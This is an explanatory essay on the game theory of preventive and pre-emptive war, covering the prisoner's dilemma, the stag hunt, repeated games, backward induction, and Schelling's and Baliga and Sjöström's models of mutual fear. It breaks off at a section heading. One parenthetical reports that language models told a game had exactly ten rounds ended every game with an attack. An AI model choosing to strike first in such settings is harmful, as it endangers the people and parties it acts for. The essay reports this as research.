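# Why Rational Agents May Defect or Strike First: The Game Theory of Preventive Attack

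## How a game can advise attack: the basic ideas

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results also depend on what other people choose. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the field its first general form in 1944, and analysts applied it to military problems almost at once. Von Neumann himself favoured an American first strike on the Soviet Union. Some of the field's simplest arguments imply that two parties who would both be better off at peace can each have good reason to attack. These arguments matter wherever two parties can hurt each other badly and no higher authority can enforce their promises, as is ordinarily the case between states.

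Xenophon, who marched with a Greek army through the Persian empire, gave an early description of the problem. Greek and Persian troops were watching each other as though they were enemies, and the Greek leader asked to talk. He told the Persians that he could find no evidence they meant harm, and that the Greeks meant none either. But he knew of people who had come to fear each other and, rushing to strike first, had done irreparable damage to others who never wanted a fight. *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024), a survey of the economics of conflict, reprints the speech.

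The reasoning that worried him starts with a Greek officer who does not want a battle. The officer thinks the Persians probably do not want one either, but he cannot be certain, and an army asleep in its tents will fare far worse than one that attacks at dawn. So even a modest doubt makes attack worth considering. He then notices that a Persian officer who is just as peaceable must have the same doubt about the Greeks. That makes a Persian attack more likely, which strengthens the case for a Greek one. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes reasoned similarly in *Leviathan*. On the reading in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, his argument requires only that each party suspect the other might cheat, even if neither is wicked.

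The outcome is puzzling because war is wasteful. Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100 to each, each has an even chance of taking it by force, and fighting would reduce each side's payoff by 20. War is then worth 30 to each on average (half of 100, minus 20), while splitting the territory evenly gives each 50. In Baliga and Sjöström's basic model, there is always a division that both sides prefer to war, as long as the prize can be divided and neither side is risk-seeking. Each side does better with a share equal to its chance of winning than by fighting for the whole, because it avoids the losses from fighting. An explanation of war must therefore include a reason why the two sides do not agree to such a division.

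### Players, payoffs and what "rational" means

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines a game as consisting of two or more players, a set of strategies for each player, and their payoffs. A strategy is a plan that covers every point at which the player might have to choose. The players' strategies together determine the outcome, and a payoff is a number that represents how much a player values that outcome. An outcome can be a prize of money or a lost war, and it can include a feeling of guilt.

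Economists use "rational" to describe how an agent's preferences fit together and guide its choices, not to mean "selfish", as people outside the field tend to assume. The chapter *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, from a Cambridge University Press book on economics, lays out the usual conditions. Preferences must be complete, so that the agent can compare any two options. They must also be transitive, so someone who prefers cherries to blueberries and blueberries to strawberries ought to prefer cherries to strawberries. A rational agent then chooses the highest-ranked option among those that seem available. Utility, the economists' word for payoff, marks an option's place in that ranking and is not a substance, like pleasure, that people try to accumulate. The theory doesn't limit what people may want. Even preferring mouse droppings to carrots is not irrational in itself, though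 it is for someone who also wants to stay healthy.

Some writers on nuclear strategy want a stricter definition of rationality. The economist Alexander Field holds that rational agents must also be "self-regarding", preferring more goods to fewer and life to death. Zagare (2018), in *Explaining the Long Peace*, objects that this would exclude both altruists and suicide bombers from the theory. The thin definition seems better, but it requires the payoffs to reflect a leader's conscience. If a president would be horrified at having killed millions of foreigners, the payoff for attacking should be lower for that reason. An analyst who still ranks a successful attack as the best possible outcome has misdescribed that president's preferences.

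### The prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma, the most famous game in the field, came out of the RAND Corporation, where the US had gathered mathematicians after the Second World War to study military strategy. In early 1950, two of them, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, had a pair of colleagues play the game a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker then added the story of two prisoners, held separately, whom a prosecutor tempts to confess against each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) recounts this history.

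Zagare gives the game a military form. Two nuclear-armed states each choose whether to wait (cooperate) or attack (defect). To defect is to serve oneself at the other's expense, which between armed parties usually means attacking. The numbers rank the outcomes for each state from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with State A's payoff first. They show only the order of preference, so 4 need not be twice as good as 2.

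| | B waits | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 3, 3 (status quo) | 1, 4 (B wins) |
| **A attacks** | 4, 1 (A wins) | 2, 2 (war) |

If B waits (the left-hand column), A gets 3 by waiting and 4 by attacking. If B attacks (the right-hand column), A gets 1 by waiting and 2 by attacking. A should therefore attack in either case, which makes attack a *dominant strategy*, a choice that is best for a player whatever the other player does. B's payoffs mirror A's, so B reasons in the same way and both states attack. Each gets 2, though each would have got 3 if both had waited.

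The table has exactly one *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own. If both states wait, either can move from 3 to 4 by attacking. If one attacks and the other waits, the victim can move from 1 to 2 by attacking too. If both attack, a state that stops on its own falls from 2 to 1, so war is the equilibrium. War is also a *Pareto-inferior outcome*, meaning that some alternative is better for at least one player and worse for none. Here the status quo is better for both.

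The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that each player needs to know only their own payoffs for the argument to work. A doesn't need to know what B wants or whether B is rational. This is also why promises are useless in the game as it stands. If B promises to wait, A does best to attack whether or not A believes the promise.

Even unselfish players can land in a prisoner's dilemma when their aims differ. Suppose two relief agencies each want only to feed the hungry in their own district, and both need the same few trucks. Each does better by raising its bid, whatever the other bids, but when both do so, both have less money left for food than if neither had.

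Philosophers dispute whether the dominance argument is sound, especially for players who think alike. But in conflicts between states, the assumed ranking of outcomes is as open to doubt as the reasoning based on it. The argument requires each state to prefer destroying a peaceful rival (a payoff of 4) to living beside it (a payoff of 3). Zagare doubts that the superpowers had this preference during the Cold War.

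### The stag hunt

Two separate pressures push a player towards attack in the prisoner's dilemma. *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity*, a study of cooperation among organisations, names them in its title. Greed is what a player gains by exploiting a cooperator instead of cooperating too, a rise in payoff from 3 to 4. Fear is what a player loses by cooperating with a defector instead of defecting too, a drop from 2 to 1. Both terms refer to differences between payoffs, not emotions.

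Take the greed away and leave the fear. Each state now ranks peace first and a successful attack on a peaceful neighbour second:

| | B waits | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 4, 4 (status quo) | 1, 3 (B wins) |
| **A attacks** | 3, 1 (A wins) | 2, 2 (war) |

This is a *stag hunt*. The name comes from a passage in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either can desert and catch a hare alone. A does best to wait if B waits (4 against 3) and to attack if B attacks (2 against 1), so neither action is dominant. The game has two Nash equilibria, one at peace and one at war. Both states prefer peace, but if each expects the other to attack, neither can do better by waiting.

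So A's choice depends on how likely an attack by B seems. If the payoffs measure how strongly A feels about each outcome, and *p* is the probability that B attacks, then waiting is worth 4(1 − *p*) + 1*p*, or 4 − 3*p*, and attacking is worth 3(1 − *p*) + 2*p*, or 3 − *p*. Attacking is better once *p* rises above one half. That threshold is very sensitive to how bad it is to be unprepared when B attacks. If the 1 becomes −10, so that waiting for an attacker means ruin, attacking is better once *p* passes 1/13, or about 8 per cent, even though A still prefers peace to every other outcome in the table.

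Game theorists call mutual attack the "risk-dominant" equilibrium when attacking is the better choice against an opponent who is equally likely to attack or wait. Some planners would go further and look only at the worst case. They would attack at any value of *p*, because the worst result of attacking (2) beats the worst result of waiting (1). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reasonably objects that worst-case reasoning suits contests in which the opponent gains from a player's losses, whereas in a stag hunt a rational opponent may be quite happy to see that player do well.

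Baliga and Sjöström think Hobbes's "war of all against all" is often wrongly described as a prisoner's dilemma, and the text they quote supports them. In Hobbes's picture, most people want peace if others will keep it, but some are wicked and nobody can tell which. In modern terms, most are *security-seekers*, who prefer peace but would attack if sufficiently sure of being attacked, and a few are *determined aggressors*, for whom attack is dominant. The game would be a prisoner's dilemma only if both players were known to be determined aggressors.

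### Why the two games need different remedies

Suppose A has to move first, in full view of B. In the stag hunt, this leads to peace. If A waits, B does best to wait as well, getting 4 instead of 3. A foresees this and waits. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same arrangement does not prevent an attack. If A waits, B attacks and gets 4. A foresees this and attacks. David Hume described two farmers in this position, who would both gain by helping with each other's harvest. The farmer whose corn ripens later will not help first because he expects no help in return, and both lose their crops.

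Security-seekers in a stag hunt mostly lack assurance that the other side will hold back. Anything that provides it can help. Baliga and Sjöström show that costly signals and even talk alone sometimes do, although in general only a binding treaty removes the danger. Players in a prisoner's dilemma would defect even with that assurance, so someone has to change their payoffs or bind them. Hobbes proposed a government that punishes people who break their promises, and armies used the same method when they shot deserters.

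Punishment may have to address both greed and fear. Suppose an outside power penalises any state that attacks a peaceful one, so that the lone attacker's payoff in the prisoner's dilemma drops from 4 to somewhere between 2 and 3. Waiting is now the best reply to waiting, which removes the greed motive. But each state may still attack for fear that the other will, so the game has become a stag hunt, and both states still need reassurance.

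Using the wrong remedy can be disastrous. A state that stands its forces down to reassure a determined aggressor gets the payoff of 1. A state that acts tough toward a security-seeker raises that side's estimate of *p* and may bring on the attack it hoped to deter. The games can be hard to tell apart, even long afterwards. The strategist Fred Iklé attributed the rush to war in the summer of 1914 to each power's fear that waiting would let the enemy strike a decisive first blow. The historian Fritz Fischer argued that Germany wanted territory and commercial expansion. Reassurance might have kept the peace if Iklé was right, but it would probably have made the German attack easier if Fischer was.

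### Pre-emptive and preventive attack

In a *pre-emptive attack*, a side strikes because it expects the other to attack very soon. The standard example is Israel's 1967 strike on Egypt, whose forces were massing in the Sinai desert, although historians still argue about whether Egypt meant to attack. In a *preventive attack*, a side strikes now because it expects the other to be stronger later. For example, Israel bombed Iraq's Osiraq nuclear facility in 1981 because it feared what Iraq might do with nuclear weapons some years later, although no Iraqi attack was imminent.

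Pre-emption makes sense only if there is a *first-strike advantage*, meaning that a side does better by attacking first than by attacking second. Without one, a side that expects an attack might as well wait to see if it comes. Prevention requires no such advantage. Baliga and Sjöström explain that an expected shift in power can lead to war even when going first brings no military benefit and neither side has any secrets, provided nobody can enforce a long-term peace.

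Pre-emption and prevention also rest on different evidence. A general who fears an imminent attack can look for massed troops and fuelled aircraft. A government worried about its neighbour's strength a decade from now has only a forecast, but it has time to try something other than attack. Governments benefit from blurring the distinction, since pre-emption is much easier to defend in public. The US National Security Strategy of 2002 worded its commitment to striking first so loosely that readers could take it to mean either pre-emption or prevention.

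### Four routes to attack

Zagare analyzes the version of the prisoner's dilemma in which one state moves before the other and finds no advantage in moving first, because both states still attack and each gets a payoff of 2. *Dominance* is therefore a reason to attack but not to attack first, and it applies only to players who would exploit a peaceful opponent.

A *known ending* can make defection the dominant choice again in relationships where repeated meetings had sustained cooperation. Players who expect to meet again can punish a defection later, which gives each of them a reason to cooperate. At a meeting that both know to be the last, no later punishment is possible. If both therefore expect defection at the end, cooperating at the meeting before it brings no later benefit either, and cooperation can unravel back to the start.

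*Mutual fear* can give players a reason to attack even when they have no wish to exploit anyone. *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, a RAND paper (Schelling, 1958), examines whether two rational players who fully understand their predicament can still fall victim to it, as each one's fear of attack increases the other's.

*Shifting power* can lead to war even when neither side has doubts about the other. The declining side may know exactly what its rival wants and may even receive a generous offer. It fights because the rival will be stronger later, and nothing will then force the rival to keep the bargain.

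## Repeated dealings, known endings and attacks that end the game

States that could attack each other today will usually face the same choice next year. The prospect of later punishment restrains them more when they care more about the future and when the victim of an attack could still hit back.

### Patience and punishment

Suppose two states play the prisoner's dilemma once a year, with no known last year. As before, each gets 3 from peace, 4 from attacking a state that waits, 2 from war and 1 from waiting while the other attacks. Because the states now add up their payoffs over the years, the numbers have to measure how much each outcome matters as well as its rank. The *discount factor*, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a payoff of 1 next year is worth today. A payoff of 3 is worth 3δ if it comes next year and 3δ² if it comes the year after. A government has a low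 δ if it is impatient or thinks the relationship may soon end.

Suppose both states follow the "grim trigger" rule, under which each waits until one of them attacks and then attacks in every later year. A state facing this rule can compare two plans.

- Keep the peace: 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)
- Attack now and fight ever after: 4 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 4 + 2δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both by (1 − δ) shows that peace is at least as good as betrayal when 3 ≥ 4 − 2δ, so δ must be at least 1/2. The same threshold comes from dividing the gain from betrayal (4 − 3) by the gap between betrayal and punishment (4 − 2). With δ at 0.9, peace is worth 30 and betrayal 22. The threat of endless war is credible because once both sides are attacking, neither does better by stopping alone.

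The general result is the *folk theorem*. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) gives the usual statement, that if players are patient enough, an equilibrium can support any feasible payoffs that give each player at least as much as it could guarantee itself. Here each state can guarantee itself 2 by attacking every year. Permanent peace gives both states more than that, so an equilibrium can support it. An equilibrium can also support an arrangement in which A attacks every fourth year and B tolerates it, because B averages about 2.5 and would get 2 by fighting. Permanent war is an equilibrium too, however patient the states are, so patience makes peace between rational players possible but not certain.

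Laboratory experiments suggest how often people reach the peaceful equilibrium. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled 15 studies with 2,415 participants and about 157,000 choices. In the repeated games, pairs played a prisoner's dilemma for money, and after each round a random draw decided whether the same pair would play another. The chance of continuing takes the place of the discount factor. Where that chance was too low for cooperation to be an equilibrium, 34 per cent of participants cooperated in the opening round of their first game, but only 14 per cent did by their seventh. Where it was high enough, the rate stayed at about 50 per cent.

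Half is low, and the reason seems to be fear of the other player. Grim trigger is worthwhile only if the other player is also willing to cooperate, because a player who opens by cooperating with a committed defector loses the first round. In the game above, a player with δ at 1/2 would have to be certain that the other will cooperate before doing the same. At 2/3, even odds are enough, and at 0.9, a one-in-nine chance is enough. In the pooled data, 56 per cent of players cooperated at the start of their seventh game where even odds were enough, compared with 16 per cent where they were not. Dal Bó and Fréchette found high cooperation only where players needed very little confidence that the other would cooperate.

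Experience also affects how strongly people respond to the chance that a game will continue. In 1978 Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan had people play one repeated game under each condition, and raising the chance of continuation from about 10 to about 90 per cent increased first-round cooperation only from 19 to 36 per cent. Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that among people playing their fifteenth such game, it would have risen from 20 to 81 per cent. People seem to learn the value of future cooperation by losing it a few times, which helps little when the first betrayal could be a nuclear war.

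### A known last round

Now suppose both states know they will play exactly ten rounds. *Backward induction* solves a game from its last move to its first. No round follows round 10, so neither state can punish the other later for attacking in it. Each faces the one-shot dilemma and attacks, whatever has happened before. The only possible punishment for attacking in round 9 would come in round 10, but both states will attack then anyway, so each considers only the payoffs of round 9 and attacks. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, back to round 1, and would also apply to a game of a thousand rounds. Over the ten rounds, each state collects 20 instead of the 30 it would have received from steady peace.

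Yet attack is dominant only in the last round. Suppose the opponent plays *tit-for-tat*, cooperating first and then copying whatever the other player did in the previous round. Attacking this opponent in all ten rounds earns 4 + 9 × 2 = 22, while waiting for nine rounds and attacking in the tenth earns 9 × 3 + 4 = 31. The case for attacking early therefore depends entirely on a prediction about the other side, and that prediction is more complicated the earlier the attack. In round 9, A must expect B to attack in round 10 whatever happens in round 9. In round 8, A must expect that B, in round 9, will expect A to attack in round 10 whatever happens, and by round 1 the chain is nine expectations long.

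Game theorists usually assume *common knowledge* of rationality, meaning that both players are rational, both know it, both know that they know it, and so on. The number of rounds must also be common knowledge. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that even a very small departure from that assumption makes cooperation possible in equilibrium.

### A little doubt about the other side

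Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, showed how doubt about the opponent can stop backward induction from ruling out cooperation. Suppose B thinks A is probably an ordinary rational player but allows a small chance, *q*, that A can only play tit-for-tat. A rational A then has a reputation worth keeping, and can keep it by imitating tit-for-tat. If A attacks unprovoked, B learns that A is not a tit-for-tat player, so backward induction applies from then on and both fight to the end.

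B also has a reason to cooperate. Suppose *q* is 5 per cent and payoffs are measured relative to war. If B cooperates until A attacks and then fights, it gains 1 a round against a tit-for-tat player and loses at most 1 in total against a rational A, which can exploit it only once. With *n* rounds left, this plan has an expected payoff of at least 0.05*n* − 0.95. Attacking from the outset gains B at most 2 in total, because A will fight back. The cooperative plan is therefore better whenever 60 or more rounds remain, even though B is 95 per cent sure that A is only pretending to be a tit-for-tat player.

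Kreps and colleagues prove that the number of rounds in which anyone attacks has an upper limit, which depends on the payoffs and the size of the doubt but not on the length of the game. With the payoffs used here, a rational A imitates tit-for-tat while more than 2 + 8/*q* rounds remain, or 162 rounds if *q* is 5 per cent. A game of 10,000 rounds is therefore peaceful almost throughout, but the result does not guarantee any peace in a game of ten rounds, because 2 + 8/*q* is more than ten for any *q* below 1. They acknowledge that their limits are loose, so cooperation may well be rational in shorter games, but their proof does not establish it.

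Cooperation can survive on a remote doubt, even if A is not a tit-for-tat player, B knows this and A knows that B knows, as long as B is unsure whether A knows that B knows. The kind of doubt also matters. Suppose each side instead suspects that the other may have stag hunt preferences and would rather keep the peace than exploit it. Long cooperation is then one equilibrium, and war throughout is another. If only one side might have these preferences and the other is known to prefer exploitation, both attack from the start. The tit-for-tat result is more hopeful because a tit-for-tat player rewards cooperation whatever the expected ending.

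### What to make of a surprising move

Other critics think backward induction fails even when players start without doubts about each other. Ken Binmore, Philip Reny and Cristina Bicchieri each made a version of this objection in the late 1980s. *Grappling With the Centipede* defends backward induction for one class of games but fairly states the objection, which is that players would have to stay confident in each other's rationality even at points that only irrational play could have reached. Suppose A cooperates in round 1. According to backward induction, no rational player would do that, so B has to give up some belief about A, and perhaps also the reason for expecting A to attack in round 2. If B now suspects that A is playing tit-for-tat, B should cooperate. And if A can foresee that, cooperating in round 1 was not obviously a mistake.

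Robert Aumann gave the main reply in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995), which proved that common knowledge of rationality leads to the backward-induction outcome in any game where players move one at a time and see every earlier move. Critics objected that the proof required players to be rational even at points they would never reach. Aumann's *On the Centipede Game* (1998) dropped that requirement for one famous example. Ann can stop at once, taking 2 and leaving Bob 1, or pass. If she passes, Bob can take 4 and leave Ann 1, or pass. If he passes, Ann can take 4 and leave Bob 3, and the sums keep growing with further passes. In the backward-induction outcome, Ann stops immediately.

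Aumann's second proof considers the latest turn that play could reach if it is common knowledge that everyone chooses rationally whenever they actually get to choose. Suppose this turn is Ann's and is not the first of the game. Bob, who moved just before, knew that Ann would stop there, and he could have done better by stopping first. That contradicts his rationality, so the latest turn that play can reach must be the first. The proof does not depend on what anyone would do after an unexpected move.

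The proof is sound, but it assumes a great deal about the players. By knowledge, Aumann means absolute certainty, which is stronger than belief with probability 1. The repeated prisoner's dilemma also differs from his games because both players move at the same time in each round. Giacomo Bonanno (2013) describes extensions of backward induction to such games, which rest on a shared belief that everyone will be rational from now on. That is close to the assumption the critics reject. Philip Pettit and Robert Sugden had argued that players who always defect are not entitled to that assumption. *Decision-making and the backward induction argument* replies that a weaker assumption is enough, namely that the players do not believe they will be irrational later.

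Halpern (2016), in *Substantive rationality and backward induction*, traces much of the disagreement to the phrase "if the player were to reach this point". Aumann proved that common knowledge of rationality implies backward induction, Robert Stalnaker proved that it does not, and each is right under his own reading of the phrase. Binmore (1997), in *Rationality and backward induction*, argues that the right reading depends on context that the formal models leave out. This seems correct, because whether B should treat an unexpected act of restraint as a blunder, a signal or a trick depends on who A is and how the two reached that point. Governments are never absolutely certain of each other's reasoning, so Aumann's theorem describes a limiting case they do not reach, and the analysis of doubt by Kreps and colleagues fits their position better.

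### People who know when the game will end

People have departed from backward induction since the earliest tests of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions informal experiments by Howard Raiffa, reported in 1951, in which neither "tutored" nor "untutored" players followed it.

Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, ran a much larger test with students at New York University. Each student played 20 or 30 games, changing partners after every game, and the instructions stated how many rounds a game would last. Some students played four-round games and others played eight-round games. In the "easy" version, whose payoffs resemble the ones used here, exploiting a cooperator earned 63 points and cooperating with one earned 51. In the "difficult" version, exploiting a cooperator earned 87, and the exploited player scored lower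 than in the easy version. Backward induction implies no cooperation in any round of any version.

| Version | First round, games 1–15 | First round, games 16–30 | Last round, games 1–15 | Last round, games 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, 8 rounds | 80% | 88% | 9% | 3% |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 49% | 45% | 10% | 4% |
| Difficult, 8 rounds | 49% | 57% | 8% | 4% |
| Difficult, 4 rounds | 29% | 20% | 4% | 3% |

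The last-round figures fit the theory well, but the first-round figures do not, and in the eight-round games they moved further from it with practice. Embrey and colleagues explain both trends by the kind of plan the students came to adopt, which was to cooperate up to some chosen round if the partner did, then defect for good. The best reply to a partner who will defect in round 7 is to defect in round 6, so players using such plans should defect earlier and earlier, one round at a time. They did so slowly. In the easy eight-round game, among pairs that got past the first round, the most common point of breakdown came about one round earlier for every ten games played. Simulations based on the students' behaviour suggest that first-round cooperation in that version could still exceed 80 per cent after a thousand games, while in the other three it would soon fall below 10 per cent.

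Longer games seem to produce more cooperation mainly because players have more rounds in which to gain from cooperating, rather than because they cannot think back through so many rounds. Embrey and colleagues chose payoffs so that a student needed the same confidence in the partner to justify cooperating in the easy four-round game as in the difficult eight-round one. Students cooperated in the first round of the two games at statistically indistinguishable rates.

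Uncertainty about when a game will end can still encourage cooperation. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005), Pedro Dal Bó compared fixed-length games with randomly ending games of the same expected length and found significantly more cooperation when the end was random. Dal Bó and Fréchette cite a similar comparison using contributions to a public good, where average contributions did not differ.

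The evidence that reputation explains early cooperation is mixed. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1993), Andreoni and Miller gave some participants an even chance of facing a computer that played tit-for-tat. These participants cooperated more than those in any other condition, as the theory of Kreps and colleagues predicts. But Embrey and colleagues describe an experiment by Caleb Cox and others in which players who moved first could see how their partners had behaved in earlier games. This should have removed the doubt on which reputation depends, yet cooperation rose.

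Some people may simply like to cooperate. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, John Duffy, Ed Hopkins and Tatiana Kornienko had people play against robots, so that kindness to a human partner could not be a motive. The players still showed a persistent bias towards cooperation, which was associated with personal traits other than cognitive ability. In a much longer experiment that Embrey and colleagues summarise, 94 people played up to 400 ten-round games over twenty weekdays. About 40 per cent never defected first, which cost them money but kept cooperation going among the rest.

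John Kagel and Peter McGee had teams of two discuss each move, and Embrey and colleagues report that the teams defected earlier than individuals did. The teams' discussions showed them trying to defect one round before their opponents, without considering that their opponents might be planning the same thing. This may be the most worrying result for conflicts between states, because staff officers and cabinets also decide in groups.

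### When the victim cannot hit back

In all these experiments, the victim of a defection can retaliate in the next round. An attack between states may be meant to prevent retaliation. Field (2014), in *Schelling, von Neumann, and the Event that Didn’t Occur*, points out that nuclear powers in a prisoner's dilemma would play it only once if they attacked in the first round. Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, models this with a game that ends as soon as either side attacks.

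Whether peace holds depends on the attacker's payoffs after the attack. Suppose the attacker gets 4 in the year of the attack and *v* in every later year. Attacking is then worth 4 + *v*δ/(1 − δ), while peace is still worth 3/(1 − δ). Peace is at least as good when δ(4 − *v*) ≥ 1. Under grim trigger the attacker faces endless war, so *v* is 2 and the threshold for δ is 1/2, as before.

If the attack disarms the victim for good, the victor keeps getting 4 in every later year. Peace would then require δ to be at least 1 divided by 0, which is impossible. Each year of peace yields 3 and each year of victory yields 4, so victory is better at any discount factor. Patience increases the advantage of attacking, and with δ at 0.9, victory is worth 40 and peace 30. No discount factor below 1 is high enough to sustain peace once *v* reaches 3, because the attacker then gives up nothing in later years.

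An attack need not be sure of success to have this effect. Suppose it disarms the victim with probability *s* and otherwise leads to endless war. The attacker then gets an average of 2 + 2*s* in each later year. A one-in-four chance of success raises the discount factor required for peace from 1/2 to 2/3, and with an even chance no discount factor is high enough. Patient rivals of this kind can keep the peace only if the aftermath of an attack is worse for the attacker than peace. The surest way to achieve this is for each to have a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate severely after absorbing a first strike.

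If a disarming attack turns repeated dealings back into a single choice, the relevant experiments are those with one-shot games. Field stresses that people regularly cooperate in these games, although the theory predicts that they won't. But cooperation tends to fall with practice. When Andreoni and Miller had people change partners after every one of 200 rounds, fewer than 30 per cent were cooperating by the last ten rounds. It is hard to know how far such findings apply to war. In the easy game of Embrey and colleagues, exploiting a cooperator brought an extra four or five cents. How people act over such small sums may not predict whether they would kill a million people or risk their country's survival.

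The calculation comes out very differently if an attack ruins the attacker as well. Let it pay 4 once and then nothing, so that *v* is 0. A lone attacker now gives up all future payoffs, and peace is the better choice whenever δ is at least 1/4. Even a known ending does less harm here. In the ninth of ten rounds, attacking pays 4 and stops the game, while waiting pays 3 and leaves a final round worth 2, so with little discounting the states can keep the peace until the tenth. That depends on valuing even the final war above having no future at all. If the final war were also worth nothing, the peace would unravel as before. (When Chupilkin told language models that there would be exactly ten rounds, every game ended in an attack.)

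Mutual attack is still an equilibrium, however much the two states value the future. If B is going to attack this year, A loses its future payoffs whatever it does, and it gets 2 by attacking and 1 by waiting. A's decision therefore depends on how likely B is to attack. If δ is 0.9 and the risk of attack is the same every year, waiting is better until that risk reaches about 60 per cent. If A gets −10 instead of 1 when caught unprepared, the threshold drops to about 16 per cent.

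## Mutual fear: how two sides that want peace can both attack

A state's risk of being attacked depends partly on how frightened the other side is. The economist Thomas Schelling illustrated this with a householder who hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. The burglar would like to leave quietly, and the householder would like to let him. But the burglar may shoot first because he thinks the householder is about to shoot. He may also shoot because he thinks the householder expects him to, or because he thinks the householder believes he is afraid of being shot.

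In his 1958 paper, Schelling looked for a "multiplier" effect, in which such fears would build on each other until even rational players attacked over a temptation too small to cause an attack by itself. The chapter of the same name in Schelling (1960), *The Strategy of Conflict*, works through several models, and the multiplier does not appear in the simplest one.

### Schelling's models

Schelling rejected modeling the problem as an endless list of the householder's worries, such as the probability that the burglar wants to shoot anyway and the probability that the burglar thinks the householder wants to. He rejected it because nothing in the approach determines the later probabilities. Each has to be guessed separately, and the list ends at an arbitrary point.

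He then gave each side a known probability, *P*, of attacking when it ought not to, through madness or by accident. In his example, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, being surprised −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. Waiting is then worth 1 − 1.5*P* and attacking 0.5 − 0.5*P*, so waiting is better as long as *P* is below one half. If *P* is 20 per cent for both sides, neither has reason to strike, each can see that the other has none, and the chance that each attacks stays at 20 per cent. If *P* is 51 per cent for side A, side B chooses to attack, A foresees this, and both attack for certain. The outcome depends on whether the original danger is enough to make one side attack, and worrying about the other's worries adds nothing. Schelling got the same all-or-nothing result when he let the two sides move in turn many times.

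The multiplier does appear if fear gradually makes people more likely to shoot. A nervous householder's finger tightens on the trigger, the burglar sees this and becomes more nervous, and the risk rises on both sides. Schelling conceded that this was closer to physiology than to rational choice. Andersson (2022) formalizes the idea in *Fear and Economic Behavior*, where a frightened player judges every action by its worst possible result. If either the householder or the burglar becomes frightened in this sense, shooting is the only equilibrium.

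Schelling found two ways the probability of attack can rise gradually with the danger when decision-makers are calmer. A committee whose members have different thresholds for attacking becomes more likely to vote for war as the danger grows, especially if chance determines who turns up to vote. A government with an imperfect warning system can also make an accidental attack more likely without ever deciding to attack. Its radar may miss incoming bombers or mistake seagulls for bombers, and for a given budget, reducing one error increases the other. When the enemy seems more dangerous, it makes sense to require less evidence before launching. That raises the risk of a launch triggered by seagulls, which gives the enemy reason to require less evidence too. Depending on the figures, the two sides' risks of launching by mistake either settle at a higher level or keep climbing.

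Both governments would be safer if both waited for better evidence before striking, but neither can see how much evidence the other requires. Schelling suggested that the richer side might be wise to pay for improvements to its enemy's warning system. One person may have to judge whether the evidence is good enough. *Arms Races and Conflict* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2019) recounts how the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov saw five American missiles on his warning system in 1983 and decided, on what he later called "a guess", that the alarm was false.

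Schelling had therefore shown how nervousness, committees and machines could compound fear, but not how two individuals could do so by reasoning alone. In his basic model, each rational player has the same known threshold for attacking, so a slightly higher risk would not lead anyone to attack.

### The cascade

In Baliga and Sjöström's model, the multiplier arises because each side is unsure how reluctant the other is to attack. Each player has a cost of attacking, which might reflect a leader's conscience or political position. Only that player knows the cost, but both know the range of possible costs. Baliga and Sjöström call the result the *Hobbesian trap*.

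Suppose two equally strong players share a prize worth 1. Peace gives each of them 0.5. War costs each side 0.1, and the winner takes the whole prize. A player who attacks a waiting opponent raises its chance of winning from 50 to 80 per cent, a first-strike advantage of 0.3. The payoffs before subtracting the attacker's private cost are as follows.

| | Other waits | Other attacks |
|---|---|---|
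| **Wait** | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| **Attack** | 0.7 | 0.4 |

Attacking gains a player 0.2 if the other waits and 0.3 if the other attacks. If *q* is the chance that the other attacks, the average gain from attacking is 0.2 + 0.1*q*, and a player attacks if its private cost is lower than that. Players with costs below 0.2 are determined aggressors, who attack whatever they expect the other to do. Those with costs between 0.2 and 0.3 are security-seekers, who attack only if they think the other is likely enough to attack. Those with costs above 0.3 never attack.

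Now suppose costs are spread evenly between 0.198 and 0.299. About 2 per cent of players are determined aggressors, and the rest are security-seekers. We can rule out the peaceful choice for one group after another, starting with the players least reluctant to attack.

1. Determined aggressors attack, so *q* is at least 0.02.
2. With *q* at 0.02, attacking is worthwhile for anyone with a cost below 0.202. That adds another 2 per cent of players, who attack only because they fear the aggressors.
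3. With *q* now at about 0.04, the limit rises to 0.204, and more players attack because they fear the previous two groups.

Each round brings in slightly more reluctant players, and the process never meets anyone reluctant enough to stop it.

| Rounds of reasoning | Players attack if their cost is below | Share who attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 2% |
| 2 | 0.202 | 4% |
| 10 | 0.217 | 19% |
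| 30 | 0.250 | 52% |
| 50 | 0.277 | 78% |
| 70 | 0.299 | 100% |

After 70 rounds every player attacks, even though nobody has made an error or misread a signal. This is the only equilibrium. Each player expects to get between 0.1 and 0.2, instead of the 0.5 that peace would have given. In about 96 per cent of these wars, neither side is a determined aggressor.

The committee in Schelling's chapter works similarly, because its members also have a range of thresholds. Baliga and Sjöström in effect use that range to describe one government's uncertainty about the other's threshold, rather than differences within a government.

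### How fragile the cascade is

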